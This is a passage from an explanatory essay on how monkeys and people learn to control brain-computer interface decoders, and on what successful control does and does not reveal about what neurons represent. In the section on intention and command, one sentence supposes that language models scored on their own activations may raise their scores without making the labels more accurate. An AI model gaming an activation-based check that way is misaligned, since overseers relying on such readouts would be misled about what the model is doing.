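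The analysis does not establish re-aiming, because it used ten factors rather than a direction of movement, and a familiar pattern need not correspond to anything the monkey could intend. An experiment by Ferrea and colleagues, who rotated a cursor's movement by 30 degrees, provides separate evidence of re-aiming. They found that signals in frontal and parietal cortex encoded the adapted motor command while the monkeys were still planning the movement.

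### Neurons outside the decoder after days of practice

These results all concern what subjects learn in hours, or a rule that one familiar strategy can solve. Longer practice with a fixed decoder has a more complicated effect. Ganguly and colleagues, in *Reversible large-scale modification of cortical networks during neuroprosthetic control* (2011), compared the neurons that fed the decoder with neighbours that did not. Preferred directions changed in both groups, which individual-neuron learning alone does not predict. But with learning, the neurons outside the decoder became less active in the task relative to those that fed it. Simple re-aiming does not predict this, because it cannot favour the neurons that feed the decoder.

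Both changes were stable from day to day, and the monkeys could still use their arms normally. Hwang and colleagues argue that the result cannot show which account is correct, because nobody knows whether the new activity also occurs during natural movement.

Neurons outside the decoder are also active alongside decoded neurons in brain areas that don't control movement. In a BCI experiment on primary visual cortex, *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed* reports that 76% of 653 neurons outside the decoder were correlated with at least one decoded neuron at the moment of success in the first session, and 69% of 675 in the last. Requiring a correlation with only one decoded neuron is a fairly low bar, but the results show that decoded neurons are rarely active on their own.

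### The trace that learning leaves

If a monkey has learned a new decoder only by re-aiming, its neurons should return to their old activity when the familiar decoder is restored and the monkey can aim straight at the target again. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that the activity did not fully return. They studied three monkeys over 43 sessions, with eight targets per session. In each session, the monkey used a familiar decoder, learned a within-manifold perturbation, and then went back to the familiar decoder.

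Because the researchers knew both decoders, they could calculate what the activity recorded with one would have done through the other. Leaving out the smoothing, an activity pattern $\mathbf{u}$ moves the cursor towards a target in direction $\mathbf{d}$ at speed

$$p = \mathbf{d}\cdot W\mathbf{u}$$

The researchers took activity recorded while the monkeys used the *familiar* decoder, before and after they learned the new one, and calculated $p$ for it with the *new* decoder's weights $W$. They called the increase in $p$ from before learning to after it the *memory trace*. It was positive on average and for 218 of the 344 targets, though in one of the three monkeys the average was not distinguishable from zero. It tended to be larger for targets where the monkey had learned more.

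A made-up example with two neurons shows how this can happen without spoiling control. Suppose the familiar decoder moves the cursor right according to neuron 1 alone, and the new decoder uses only neuron 2. Before learning the new decoder, the monkey moves the cursor right through the familiar one by changing the two firing rates by 10 and 0. Afterwards, it changes them by 10 and 5. The cursor moves exactly as before because the familiar decoder ignores neuron 2, but the second pattern would also partly work through the new decoder.

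The real traces were mostly in combinations of firing that had no effect on the cursor through the familiar decoder. Traces were larger for the 48 targets that the monkeys reached faster than before learning than for the other 296, so the trace was not a by-product of worse control. Slow drift in the recordings is an unlikely explanation, because drift that increased the trace for one target would tend to reduce it for the opposite one, and the average over all eight targets was still positive.

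### Searching a few variables

Re-aiming does not obviously explain some of the results so far, especially the extra shift in wrongly decoded neurons and the learning of decoders that require new patterns. Menendez developed a model of re-aiming in a thesis, and the 2025 paper *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control* uses that model to show that re-aiming can explain more than it seems to.

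The model's motor cortex has 256 neurons with random connections that never change. Neurons upstream drive it, and a short list of numbers, the *command variables*, sets how they fire. These variables could be the direction and speed of an intended reach, or something less obvious, such as posture. For each target, the model looks for the command variables $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ that make this sum as small as possible:

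$$|\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{r}(\boldsymbol{\theta})|^2 + \gamma E(\boldsymbol{\theta})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^*$ is the cursor velocity needed for the target, $\mathbf{r}(\boldsymbol{\theta})$ is the firing that the command produces after one second, $E$ is the energy used by the upstream firing, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily that energy is penalized.

With two command variables, the model did well on within-manifold perturbations and badly on outside-manifold ones, as monkeys do in a single session. One reviewer noted that this was expected given the model's assumptions. The same two variables had produced the calibration data that defined the manifold, so changing them could produce little activity outside it.

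The model also predicts an effect that nobody had looked for before. Firing rates can rise a long way but cannot fall below zero, so it is easier to increase the whole population's activity than to decrease it. Through a new decoder, the average firing pattern pushes the cursor in a particular direction, and the model predicts that the monkey will achieve its fastest movements near that direction. In data from 46 monkey sessions, the possible speed towards a target fell as the angle from that direction grew, with a correlation of −0.41 (−0.66 in the model). This leaves most of the variation unexplained.

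When the model could vary more than two command variables, its results could resemble individual-neuron learning. With 15 to 20 variables, it controlled outside-manifold decoders as well as it controlled within-manifold ones with two. It also reproduced the extra shift in wrongly decoded neurons, which did not appear with only two variables. The model could not adjust any neuron separately, but the extra variables affect different neurons to different degrees, and the search settles on a mixture that happens to shift the wrongly decoded neurons more. Jarosiewicz and colleagues had suggested this explanation in terms of imagined posture.

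The same goes for the control of single neurons. In 500 randomly chosen pairs of model neurons, re-aiming could usually make at least one neuron fire more than the other. It failed mainly when the two were strongly correlated. In an earlier experiment, mice also did worse when the neurons were more correlated beforehand.

The model does not explain how a subject finds the right command variables, and it does not reproduce the fading activity of neurons outside the decoder when only a few variables change. Since the variables can stand for almost anything, "re-aiming" with 20 of them is a much looser idea than aiming at a different target, and a subject doing it might have no sense of intending another movement.

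### Changing the connections instead

Other models assume that practice changes the connections between neurons. The usual method for training artificial networks is *gradient descent*, which changes every connection a little in the direction that most reduces the error. In the simplest case, inputs $x_j$ reach neuron $i$ through connections $U_{ij}$, and the decoder turns the neurons' firing into cursor velocity. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the difference between the desired velocity and the actual one, gradient descent changes each connection by

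$$\Delta U_{ij} = \eta\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e})\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the decoder's column of weights for neuron $i$, that is, the push it gives the cursor. A neuron that pushes in the direction of the error strengthens its active inputs, and a neuron that pushes the other way weakens them. For a neuron outside the decoder, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is zero and nothing changes, exactly as individual-neuron learning predicts. (If the neurons are connected to each other, those outside the decoder can affect those inside it, and the prediction is less clean.)

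$\mathbf{w}_i$ is stored in the experimenter's computer, so a brain would have to estimate each neuron's effect or learn by trial and error, keeping random variations that are followed by a better result.

Trial and error is slow when there are many quantities to vary. If $N$ quantities vary at random on every trial, the typical effect of any one of them is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of their combined effect. Averaging over $T$ trials reduces the interference from the others by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so it takes roughly $N$ trials to tell whether changing a particular quantity helps. Two command variables require only a handful of trials. The small simulated cortex has about 6,500 connections, with one in ten possible connections present, and a real motor cortex has trillions of synapses. The monkeys in the 2014 study had 400 to 600 trials with each new decoder.

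This argument makes it unlikely that changes in synapses throughout motor cortex explain learning within a session. It applies much less to learning over days, and it doesn't show that synapses stay fixed. *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* (Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, 2025) draws on experiments that track connections in the living brain while an animal learns to use a BCI, and accounts for the changes in local connections with a rule that approximates gradient ascent.

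The behaviour of the decoded neurons alone may not be enough to choose between the models. Hwang and colleagues mention a simulation in which each neuron learned from its own random variations and reward. This rule reproduced both the shared and the extra shifts that Jarosiewicz and colleagues had found, as does the re-aiming model. However, Gurnani et al. found that their networks resembled monkeys more closely when only the inputs changed. The two possibilities could both be true, and *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) concludes that a combination of learning methods fits the monkey data best, with some of the change still unexplained.

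Subjects may first look for a familiar intention that works, while slower changes refine the result over days. When monkeys practised with partly wrong decoders for several days, the difference between correctly and wrongly decoded neurons did emerge gradually. The re-aiming model can also explain this if the monkeys began by varying two command variables and later used more.

### When the intention is not the command

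Re-aiming means that a subject can succeed by intending something other than what the decoder's output is supposed to represent. Under the reversed rule, the woman in the parietal experiment moved the cursor to the upper target by attempting to move her wrist down. If she aimed the opposite way every time, someone who took the cursor's position as her intention would have been wrong on the 84% of trials that counted as successes and right on the rest.

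Her neurons still distinguished upward from downward wrist movements in the same way as before, and the reversed decoder mislabeled those movements. Practice improved her control without making the labels more accurate. Language models that receive scores based on their own activations may also be able to improve their scores without making the labels more accurate.

She could explain her strategy because it was simple and the researchers asked after every trial. A monkey can't explain its strategy, and a person who has settled on some mixture of imagined posture, effort and attention might not be able to either. In those cases, the activity of neurons outside the decoder may be the only sign that the subject has substituted one intention for another.

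## Does good control show what the neurons carry?

Researchers had deliberately reversed the decoder used by the woman who hit the upper target by trying to move her wrist down. When a biomimetic decoder works well, its success may be evidence that the neurons carry what the decoder assumes. How strong that evidence is depends partly on what "carry" means.

### Four claims about a readout

Suppose a mechanic fits a car with a speedometer that works from the pitch of the engine. In a fixed gear, the pitch rises with speed, so speed is *decodable* from the sound. With the car parked and out of gear, the driver can still *control* the readout, using the accelerator to bring the needle to any number a passenger calls out. The car's cruise control *uses* speed, because it opens the throttle when the speed drops, but it gets the speed from a sensor on the wheel. The sensor's signal *represents*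 speed, and the engine's sound doesn't, because nothing in the car depends on it.

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) defines a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because of that information. If neurons represent a variable, there must be some way to decode it from them, though researchers may not have found it. But a variable can also be decodable from neurons whose firing has no effect on what the brain does with that variable, so successful decoding doesn't show that the neurons represent it.

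Successful control does not establish any of the other claims. The shuffled decoder could not reliably predict the monkey's arm position, yet the monkey learned to use it. The man who spelled with two tones used neurons that had shown no consistent response when he attempted or imagined movements.

### The argument from control to content

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The decoder's design assumes that the neurons carry a variable C, such as intended velocity.
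2. The subject controls the decoder's output well.
3. Good control would be unlikely if the neurons did not carry C.
4. So the neurons probably carry C.

The decoder's formula doesn't include the assumption about C, so someone else could assume that the neurons carry intended force and reach a different conclusion with the same decoder and the same steps. "Good control" must also mean more than hitting targets, because a user who sees the cursor can steer it to the target even when the decoder is 60 degrees off.

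But the argument mainly depends on whether good control really would be unlikely without C. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If $G$ stands for good control and $\bar{C}$ for the neurons not carrying C, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(\bar{C} \mid G)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar{C})} \times \frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(G \mid \bar{C})}$$

The left side is the odds on C after seeing good control, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of the evidence.

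Suppose that practice leads to good control with 9 in 10 correct decoders and 8 in 10 arbitrary ones. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has tried enough arbitrary decoders to measure the second one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Seeing good control should therefore raise a researcher's confidence that the neurons carry C from 50% to 53%, or from 80% to 82%. Ten successes in ten independent experiments would multiply the odds by only 3.2.

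Failure would be stronger evidence than success. With the same numbers, 1 in 10 correct decoders fail and 2 in 10 arbitrary ones do, so a single failure halves the odds that the decoder is correct and lowers the first researcher's confidence from 50% to 33%.

Success is more informative when the subject has had little time to practise, because most arbitrary decoders are hard to learn in an hour. But it mainly shows that the decoder fits the patterns the neurons normally produce. The next table, which also uses made-up numbers, separates fitting these patterns from being right about what the neurons carry. It assumes that a decoder that is right about what they carry also fits the patterns.

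| The decoder is | Probability beforehand | Chance of good control within an hour | Probability after good control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about content | 33% | 80% | 55% |
| Wrong about content, but fits the usual patterns | 33% | 60% | 41% |
| Wrong about content, and doesn't fit the usual patterns | 33% | 5% | 3% |

If the subject succeeds quickly, the decoder almost certainly (97%) fits the usual patterns. The probability that it is right about content also rises, from 33% to 55%, but knowing only that the decoder fits would already have raised it to 50%. Designers calibrate biomimetic decoders on the subject's own activity, so these decoders should nearly always fit. For them, quick success helps distinguish only between the first two rows, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33.

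### Direction or muscles

The problem is hardest when the rival variables are correlated in natural movement, as they are for primary motor cortex. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether its neurons encode the direction of a movement or the activity of muscles. Chirimuuta notes that some laboratories have described the area one way and some the other, depending on the experiments they ran.

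A simple model shows why tuning curves don't settle the matter. Imagine a neuron that drives a muscle pulling the hand in the direction $\theta_0$. To push the hand in direction $\theta$ with force $f$, the muscle changes its pull in proportion to how well the two directions line up, that is, by $f\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$. If the neuron's firing follows the muscle's pull, its rate is

$$D = b_0 + c_1\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

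where $c_1$ is proportional to $f$. This is the same cosine curve that Georgopoulos and colleagues fitted to the direction of movement in 1982. The neuron has a preferred direction even though, by construction, it carries muscle activity.

A velocity decoder calibrated on such neurons will fit well. When the monkey tries to push its hand to the right, the cursor will move right, just as it would if the neurons carried direction. In this model, both hypotheses predict equally good control, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and successful control is not evidence for either over the other. Real muscles are more complicated, but the hypotheses would still be hard to separate without a task in which direction and force vary independently.

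*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes the general point with a simulation in which a decoder based on the decimal features of numbers could recover their binary representation. The two number systems are different codes, but one maps systematically onto the other, and this is enough for decoding to work.

Motor cortex BCIs have worked with decoders based on different variables, so good control with one decoder does not show that the neurons carry its variable. Most movement BCIs predict position or velocity, as Chhatbar and Francis (2013) point out in *Towards a Naturalistic Brain-Machine Interface*. Their own system combined position with torque, the turning force at a joint, and its control generalised to new dynamics. Moritz and colleagues got good results when the firing of single neurons controlled the current that stimulated muscles, and equally good results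 when the current rose as the firing fell. If good control revealed what neurons carry, the neurons in the reversed arrangement would carry the opposite of muscle force.

Chirimuuta mentions Meel Velliste's suggestion that motor cortex can both encode direction and control muscles, and can switch between the two outside the laboratory as well. She thinks this reuse of existing abilities can't be the whole explanation, because experiments also find structural changes in the neural circuits, such as altered directional tuning. But altered tuning is weak evidence of structural change, because re-aiming also alters measured tuning.

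### A lamprey on a motorised platform

Philosophers have debated what a working hybrid of brain and machine can reveal about the brain. In *Simulation experiments in bionics* (2009), Edoardo Datteri asked what conditions experiments with such hybrids must meet. One condition was that "one has to exclude that bionic implantations produce plastic changes" in the animal, meaning lasting changes in its neurons or their connections.

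His main example was an experiment by Zelenin and colleagues on the lamprey, an eel-like fish that rights itself when turbulence tips it to one side. The researchers wanted to know how a pathway through the spinal cord turns the firing of certain brainstem neurons into rolling movements. They guessed a simple rule and built a motorised device that followed it. Then they disabled the natural pathway and let the brainstem neurons drive the device instead. The lamprey still stabilised itself about as well as before, so they concluded that the natural pathway follows the same rule.

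If the lamprey's brain had adapted to the device, the animal might have stabilised itself as well with a device that followed the wrong rule. Datteri's condition rules this out, and so makes success unlikely when the assumption is false, as the third premise of the argument from control requires. Datteri (2016), in *The Epistemic Value of Brain–Machine Systems for the Study of the Brain*, adds that Zelenin and colleagues tested the lamprey right after connecting the device, without any training, so it probably had no time to adapt.

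The condition is not sufficient, however, because feedback can hide errors without any plastic change. Suppose the brainstem neurons fire in proportion to the tilt $\phi$, and the device turns the animal back at a speed proportional to their firing. Then

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -g\phi$$

where $g$ combines the strength of the neurons' response with that of the device. For any positive $g$, the animal returns to upright. A device that is twice as strong as the natural pathway gets it there in half the time. Stability alone would therefore show only that the device turns the animal the right way. To learn more about the rule, the researchers have to compare the speed and course of the recovery with those of an intact lamprey.

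The same goes for monkeys and people, who can steer a cursor through some wrong decoders without any lasting change in the brain.

### What a working prosthesis proves

Carl Craver, another philosopher of neuroscience, argued in 2010 that a working prosthesis proves less than people tend to think. He distinguished several ways in which a model or device can be valid:

| Kind of validity | Requirement | Applied to a decoder and robotic arm |
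|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The device can do the job of the part it replaces | The monkey can reach and grasp with it |
| Phenomenal | Its inputs and outputs are related as they are in the natural part | The same firing would have moved the real arm in the same way |
| Mechanistic | Its parts, activities and organisation resemble the natural ones | It works inside as the spinal cord and muscles do |

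A successful prosthesis has affordance validity by definition, but it may lack the other kinds of validity. Craver pointed out that a heart-lung machine keeps a patient alive without working like a heart or lungs. He concluded that being able to replace an organ without copying how it works helps engineers but is "a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers".

The shuffled decoder is a clear example of what he meant. The monkey controlled the cursor well with it, but the same firing would not have produced a matching arm movement.

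Datteri accepts Craver's logic but thinks it supports less scepticism than Craver drew from it. Craver wrote that he knew of no device that uses just the brain inputs that normally move the limbs, but the lamprey's device ran on the same neurons as the pathway it replaced. Datteri also argues that behaviour can narrow down the possible mechanisms even if it can't single one out. His example is a robot lobster built to track a chemical to its source with a strategy its designers thought lobsters might use. The robot kept failing, so the designers rejected the strategy as a model of the animal.

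The lobster is a case of learning from failure, and the illustrative numbers above suggest that failures provide most of the evidence. When a prosthesis works, its mechanism remains a candidate, as Datteri says, but this is little progress if many other mechanisms would have worked too.

None of Craver's kinds of validity is about what neurons represent. Phenomenal validity comes closest, but even a decoder that perfectly matched the natural path from firing to movement would show only which movement each firing pattern produces. It would not show whether the pattern does this by specifying a direction, a set of muscle forces or something else.

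### Does plasticity matter?

Chirimuuta rejected the no-plasticity condition because she thought it would rule out far too much. Almost every BCI depends on the user's brain adapting to it, and so do many experiments without implants. In vision research, for example, people and animals practise telling apart artificial patterns until they stop improving. This practice changes neurons in the visual cortex, and researchers typically record only afterwards. She argued that if plasticity disqualifies BCI studies, it should disqualify much of this work too.

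In his 2016 reply in *Minds and Machines*, Datteri says he meant the condition for only one kind of experiment. He distinguishes "simulation-replacement" from "stimulation-connection" studies.

| | Replacement study | Connection study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the study | The part of the animal that the device replaces | The part of the brain that the device connects to |
| Main evidence | Whether the animal with the device behaves like an intact one | Recordings of neural activity while the animal uses the device |
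| Example | The lamprey | Monkeys learning to use a cursor or robotic arm |
| Effect of plasticity | Can make a wrong device look right | Often what the researchers want to study |

On this account, the condition does not apply to most BCI research or to ordinary experiments with training. The lamprey experiment was the only one Datteri knew of that had used the replacement method.

The reply answers Chirimuuta's objection to the condition itself. Her reading was understandable, though. She says the 2009 paper listed motor cortex BCI studies among those that break the condition and used this to cast doubt on how much such studies can contribute to neuroscience.

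The argument from control to content doesn't fit neatly into either column. It is about the neurons that the device connects to, as in a connection study, but its evidence is successful behaviour, as in a replacement study. The condition exists because behaviour can succeed for the wrong reason, so it should apply to this argument too. A researcher can welcome plasticity when studying how neurons change during practice, but not when citing good control as proof of what the neurons carried all along.

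### Principles that survive learning

Chirimuuta also replied that Craver had left out *organisational validity*, which a model has if it follows the same general principles as the brain, even if its parts and connections differ. Practice may change which neurons do what without changing the principles by which they work together, and a BCI could reveal those principles by showing what stays the same.

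Her main example is an experiment that Carmena and colleagues published in 2003. Two monkeys with electrodes in several frontal and parietal areas used a pole to move a cursor and gripped it to change the cursor's size. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to the recorded neural activity, then disconnected the pole and let the decoder control the cursor, in some trials through a robotic arm. The monkeys kept moving the pole at first but later held their arms still. *Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface* reports that in experiments with a similar design, recordings from the monkeys' muscles confirmed that the muscles were inactive at this stage.

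Directional tuning weakened as soon as the decoder took over, and weakened further when the monkeys stopped moving their arms. It recovered gradually as control improved, but never reached its original strength.

Carmena and colleagues related these results to two views of motor cortex. One holds that tuning depends on the physics of the movement and on *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are, and the other that it reflects abstract goals. The drop in tuning when the arms stopped moving suggested that proprioception matters. But tuning had already dropped before the arms stopped, and it later grew stronger while the arms were motionless and the monkeys could judge the cursor only by sight. The researchers took this as evidence that abstract goals matter too, and proposed that the brain had built the robot arm's dynamics into its own representations.

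Chirimuuta says that for her purposes the inferences needn't be correct, as long as the researchers were asking about a general principle and not a particular circuit. That is enough to show that researchers can use BCIs to ask such questions, but answering them requires sound inferences, and the inference from recovering tuning has a problem.

Datteri explains that the researchers measured tuning as the relation between firing and the cursor's movement. Once the decoder is in control, it calculates the cursor's movement from the firing. For the cursor to move reliably towards different targets, at least some of the neurons must fire differently for different directions. Better control therefore strengthens the measured tuning somewhat, whatever the neurons represent. The monkeys might also have become better at imagining arm movements, which would not require their brains to represent the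 robot arm.

The early drop has a similar weakness as evidence. While the monkeys were still moving the pole, the cursor followed the decoder's imperfect predictions rather than the arm itself, so the neurons' activity would have been less closely related to the cursor's movement even if they carried arm direction exactly as before.

Chirimuuta's other examples come from a list of eight principles in a 2009 review by Nicolelis and Lebedev. One is that the brain spreads information about a movement over many neurons. They support this with BCI research in which it took about 50 neurons to drive a robotic limb accurately. Chirimuuta notes that other groups have managed with fewer. The number a decoder needs depends on which neurons the electrodes reach and how accurate the decoder has to be, so it doesn't measure how many neurons the brain uses to move an arm.

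In Carmena and colleagues' experiment, 33 to 56 neurons in primary motor cortex were enough to predict every measured aspect of the movement. In the supplementary motor area, 16 to 19 were enough for the position and speed of the hand, though not for the force of the grip. Datteri points out that these figures come from the phase in which the monkeys used the pole. They depend on ordinary recording and decoding, so they don't show that controlling a device has any special value as evidence.

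A finding published a year after Chirimuuta's paper supports her general idea better than these examples do. Monkeys quickly learn decoders inside the intrinsic manifold but not those outside it. This finding is about a principle of organisation, not particular neurons, and it required a BCI because no one can rewire a monkey's arm to respond to a chosen combination of neurons.

She goes further and assumes that what motor cortex encodes can stay the same through learning. But learning may change what it encodes. In the two-neuron example, neuron B may come to carry rightward velocity only because the swapped decoder rewarded it for doing so.

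She also accepts two other conditions from Datteri's 2009 paper, that the interface causes no uncontrolled disturbance and that the same regularities govern the natural and the hybrid system. She argues that BCI users meet these conditions because the changes in their brains are like those in ordinary skill learning. But Datteri's original wording of the second condition requires the artificial part to follow the same regularity as the part it replaces. A shuffled decoder doesn't, so his wording would exclude some of the most informative experiments on learning. Her looser version allows them but makes it harder to tell when an experiment violates the condition.

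### Decodable is not the same as represented

The argument from control depends on the assumption that the original decoder at least picked out the right variable in the calibration data. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject a similar assumption in brain imaging, that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They call this assumption the "decoder's dictum".

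They trace it to an idea about linear classifiers, which add up weighted signals much as a neuron adds up its inputs. If such a simple method can extract the information, other neurons should be able to extract it too, and so the brain probably uses it. Researchers already distrust complicated, nonlinear classifiers because these can find information that the brain could never use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because they will use anything that distinguishes the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

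Their main evidence comes from the visual system, where scientists know a good deal about the neurons from other methods. Primary visual cortex represents the orientation of lines in columns of neurons about two millimetres across in humans. A classifier can decode orientation from a typical brain scan, even though the scan measures blocks of tissue larger than the columns, which should prevent the classifier from reading them directly. It may be using the uneven way the scan samples the columns, a bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image.

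Decoding accuracy can misrank brain areas by how strongly they represent a feature. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+. But V5/MT+ specialises in motion and most of its cells encode direction, while fewer than half of the cells in primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Classifiers can also fail to decode information that neurons carry. They could not read a face's identity from scans of certain brain areas in macaques, although recordings from single neurons showed that these areas represent it strongly.

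Linking the decoded information to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. In one experiment, researchers could decode a shape's category from the lateral occipital cortex when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In early visual areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was correct. This suggests that the brain used the information in the lateral occipital cortex. But a region can also predict behaviour because its information is correlated with other information that the brain uses.

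Some research on BCIs does draw conclusions about neural function from decodability. Carmena and colleagues showed that they could predict several aspects of movement from each area they recorded. They then relied on the decoder's dictum to conclude that every area has neurons that "represent multiple motor parameters". So Ritchie and colleagues are too generous when they say that, because its aims are practical, BCI research doesn't draw such conclusions.

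### What control does establish

Good control shows more than decodability does, because it shows that the subject can change the activity to suit a goal. But it doesn't show that the brain uses the information. For firing in motor cortex to represent intended velocity in the brain, other parts of the brain would have to read it as intended velocity. Success with a BCI doesn't show that they do, because the brain produces the firing and a computer reads it.

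Good control proves most directly that the activity differs with the subject's goal. The computer calculates the cursor's path from the recorded firing, so if the cursor goes quickly and directly to whichever of eight targets the task requires, the firing must differ between the targets. Someone who later ran the recordings through the same decoder could usually tell which target the monkey had been heading for. This is true for both shuffled and fitted decoders, whatever the designer assumed.

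Good control also shows that the subject can produce the required firing voluntarily, provided that the experimenter has ruled out luck, as Ganguly and Carmena did. The speed of learning is evidence of how close the required patterns are to familiar ones. Finally, control shows that the device works. Craver calls this affordance validity, and it is what matters most to a paralysed user.

Practice can make the designer's assumption true in one sense. If the brain and the computer count as a single system, the neurons' firing represents a cursor velocity within that system, because the computer moves the cursor according to that firing. But this would be equally true of a decoder with random weights, and it does not show what the neurons carried before the experiment or what they will carry once the computer is off.

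## Tests that do bear on a decoder's content

Users can learn to control a wrong decoder, so a useful test of a decoder's content should give different results for a right decoder and a wrong one that the user has mastered.

| Test | If the decoder's assumption is right | If the user has learned to drive a wrong decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Predict movements recorded before any practice | Accurate | Inaccurate |
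| Measure the first seconds of use | Good from the start | Poor at first, then better |
| Change the posture, load or task without refitting | Still accurate | Wrong where the assumed variable and the real one come apart |
| Record neurons outside the decoder | Same tuning as in natural movement | Changed tuning, if the user re-aims |
| Give an arbitrary decoder equal practice | The arbitrary decoder stays worse | The two end up about equal |
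| Stimulate or silence the neurons | The assumed variable changes | Something else changes, or nothing |

None of these tests is decisive, and each can mislead in its own way.

### Before practice and just after it begins

Testing a decoder's predictions on recorded data can identify some wrong decoders that testing control can't. The shuffled decoder that Ganguly and Carmena's monkey mastered failed this test. But a wrong decoder can pass if the variable it assumes is correlated with the one the neurons encode. In *The impact of task context on predicting finger movements*, Mender, Nason-Tomaszewski and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys that moved their fingers to control a virtual hand. One monkey also had electrodes in its muscles, and its muscle activity could be predicted by linear decoders about as accurately as its finger movement, as long as the decoders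 were tested under the same conditions as in calibration.

The first moments of use are informative because an arbitrary decoder can take a long time to learn. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, Liu and Schieber (2020) picked four motor cortex units at random and assigned each a different direction to push a cursor (up, down, left or right). To exceed 80% success, one monkey needed an average of about 12 days per set of units and the other about 15, even though the researchers had cut the required time on the target from 600 milliseconds to 50.

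Some fitted decoders work within minutes. In *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements* (2023), a participant attempted to press each finger eight times, which took about two and a half minutes. The decoder then identified with 86% accuracy which finger she was trying to press, where guessing would give 17%. She could not steer an answer towards the right finger the way a user steers a cursor. But the 86% is an average over ten sessions, so she may have learned something between them. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reports that in a participant's first session, after 30 minutes of calibration, the system decoded his attempted speech from a 50-word vocabulary with 0.44% of words wrong.

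Such quick success shows that the decoders fitted activity these users could already produce, but it doesn't show what that activity represented. A decoder can fit the response to a cue on the screen and keep working as long as similar cues appear.

### Springs and a bent wrist

Changing the conditions can separate variables that were correlated during calibration. Mender and colleagues did this by attaching springs that resisted the bending of the monkeys' fingers, flexing the wrist 23 degrees, or both. The fingers moved at nearly the same speed as before, but the muscles had to work differently. In one session with the springs, activity in the muscles that bend the fingers rose by an average of 91.9% during bending.

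If the neurons carry only finger velocity, their firing should stay the same with the springs, and a velocity decoder calibrated without springs should remain accurate. A muscle decoder calibrated without springs would still predict the amount of muscle activity used without them, which is only 1/1.92, or 52%, of the real amount. If the neurons instead carry muscle activity, the movement-related part of their firing should nearly double, the muscle decoder should remain accurate, and the velocity decoder should overestimate the speed by 92%.

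The recordings fit the velocity account better, but not perfectly. Across the altered conditions, mean squared error rose by an average of 188.7% for the muscle decoders, 68.2% for finger position and 11.4% for finger velocity. Most changes in neural activity on single electrodes were 10% or less, although this may understate the change because the measure includes background noise unrelated to movement. About half of the movement-related electrodes still changed significantly with the springs, and predictions of finger position were often biased towards bending, as they would be if the neurons partly reflected muscle effort.

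When the monkeys controlled the virtual hand with their brain activity, these errors almost disappeared. The researchers gave them a decoder calibrated under normal conditions and then added the springs, bent the wrist, or both. Performance changed significantly in only one of 15 such tests, in which the monkey took 13% (86 milliseconds) longer to reach the target.

The researchers also had the monkeys alternate between decoders calibrated under normal and altered conditions, with the hand in its normal state. This made more difference, significantly changing at least one measure of performance in 11 of 15 sessions, but only two sessions were worse on all three measures. With the decoders from altered conditions, the monkeys tended to compensate slightly by aiming beyond the target when bending the fingers. Transfer is therefore a much better test on recordings than in closed-loop use, where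 the user can quickly make up for the decoder's errors.

A decoder's failure to transfer to a new task is also ambiguous. *Implicit Grasp Force Representation in Human Motor Cortical Recordings* (2018) describes a person with tetraplegia who attempted to grasp familiar objects of different weights and textures. Motor cortex activity contained information about grasp force during the attempted grasp, but little while the object was being carried. According to *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* (2025), the grasp force signal disappears when the arm moves at the same time. A force decoder calibrated on grasping alone would therefore fail once the arm moved, even if the relation it assumed between firing and force was correct for grasping. This failure would rule out a fixed relation, but the neurons may still carry information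 about force in some tasks.

Some users can work around a variable that is missing from the decoder. Movement decoders cannot predict the force on an object. *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity* (2025) points out that a user may therefore have to imagine the hand inside the object to squeeze it harder.

### Other neurons and other decoders

Recording neurons outside the decoder can reveal this kind of substitution. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, the untrained neurons flipped their preferences along with the trained ones. But individual-neuron learning leaves the neurons outside the decoder unchanged, as a correct decoder would, so the decoded neurons need checking too. If the assumption is right, neither group should change its tuning between natural movement and BCI control.

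Liu and Schieber recorded from six areas of frontal and parietal cortex. The four neurons that drove the cursor changed their preferred directions, and so did neurons outside the decoder in most of the areas. This looks like re-aiming, but the monkeys held a joystick in the natural task and had their arm restrained during BCI control, and restraint alone could change the tuning of many neurons. A cleaner comparison would use a fitted decoder and an arbitrary one, with the arm restrained for both.

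Comparing the two kinds of decoder after equal practice also shows how much of the final performance depends on a natural relation. Nobody seems to have done this with large groups of people with brain implants. *Biomimetic versus arbitrary motor control strategies for bionic hand skill learning* (Schone, Udeozor and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with muscle signals. About 20 people learned to control a bionic hand by making the gesture they wanted it to make. Another 20 used unrelated gestures, such as holding up a certain number of fingers. Both groups trained for two to three hours on each of four days.

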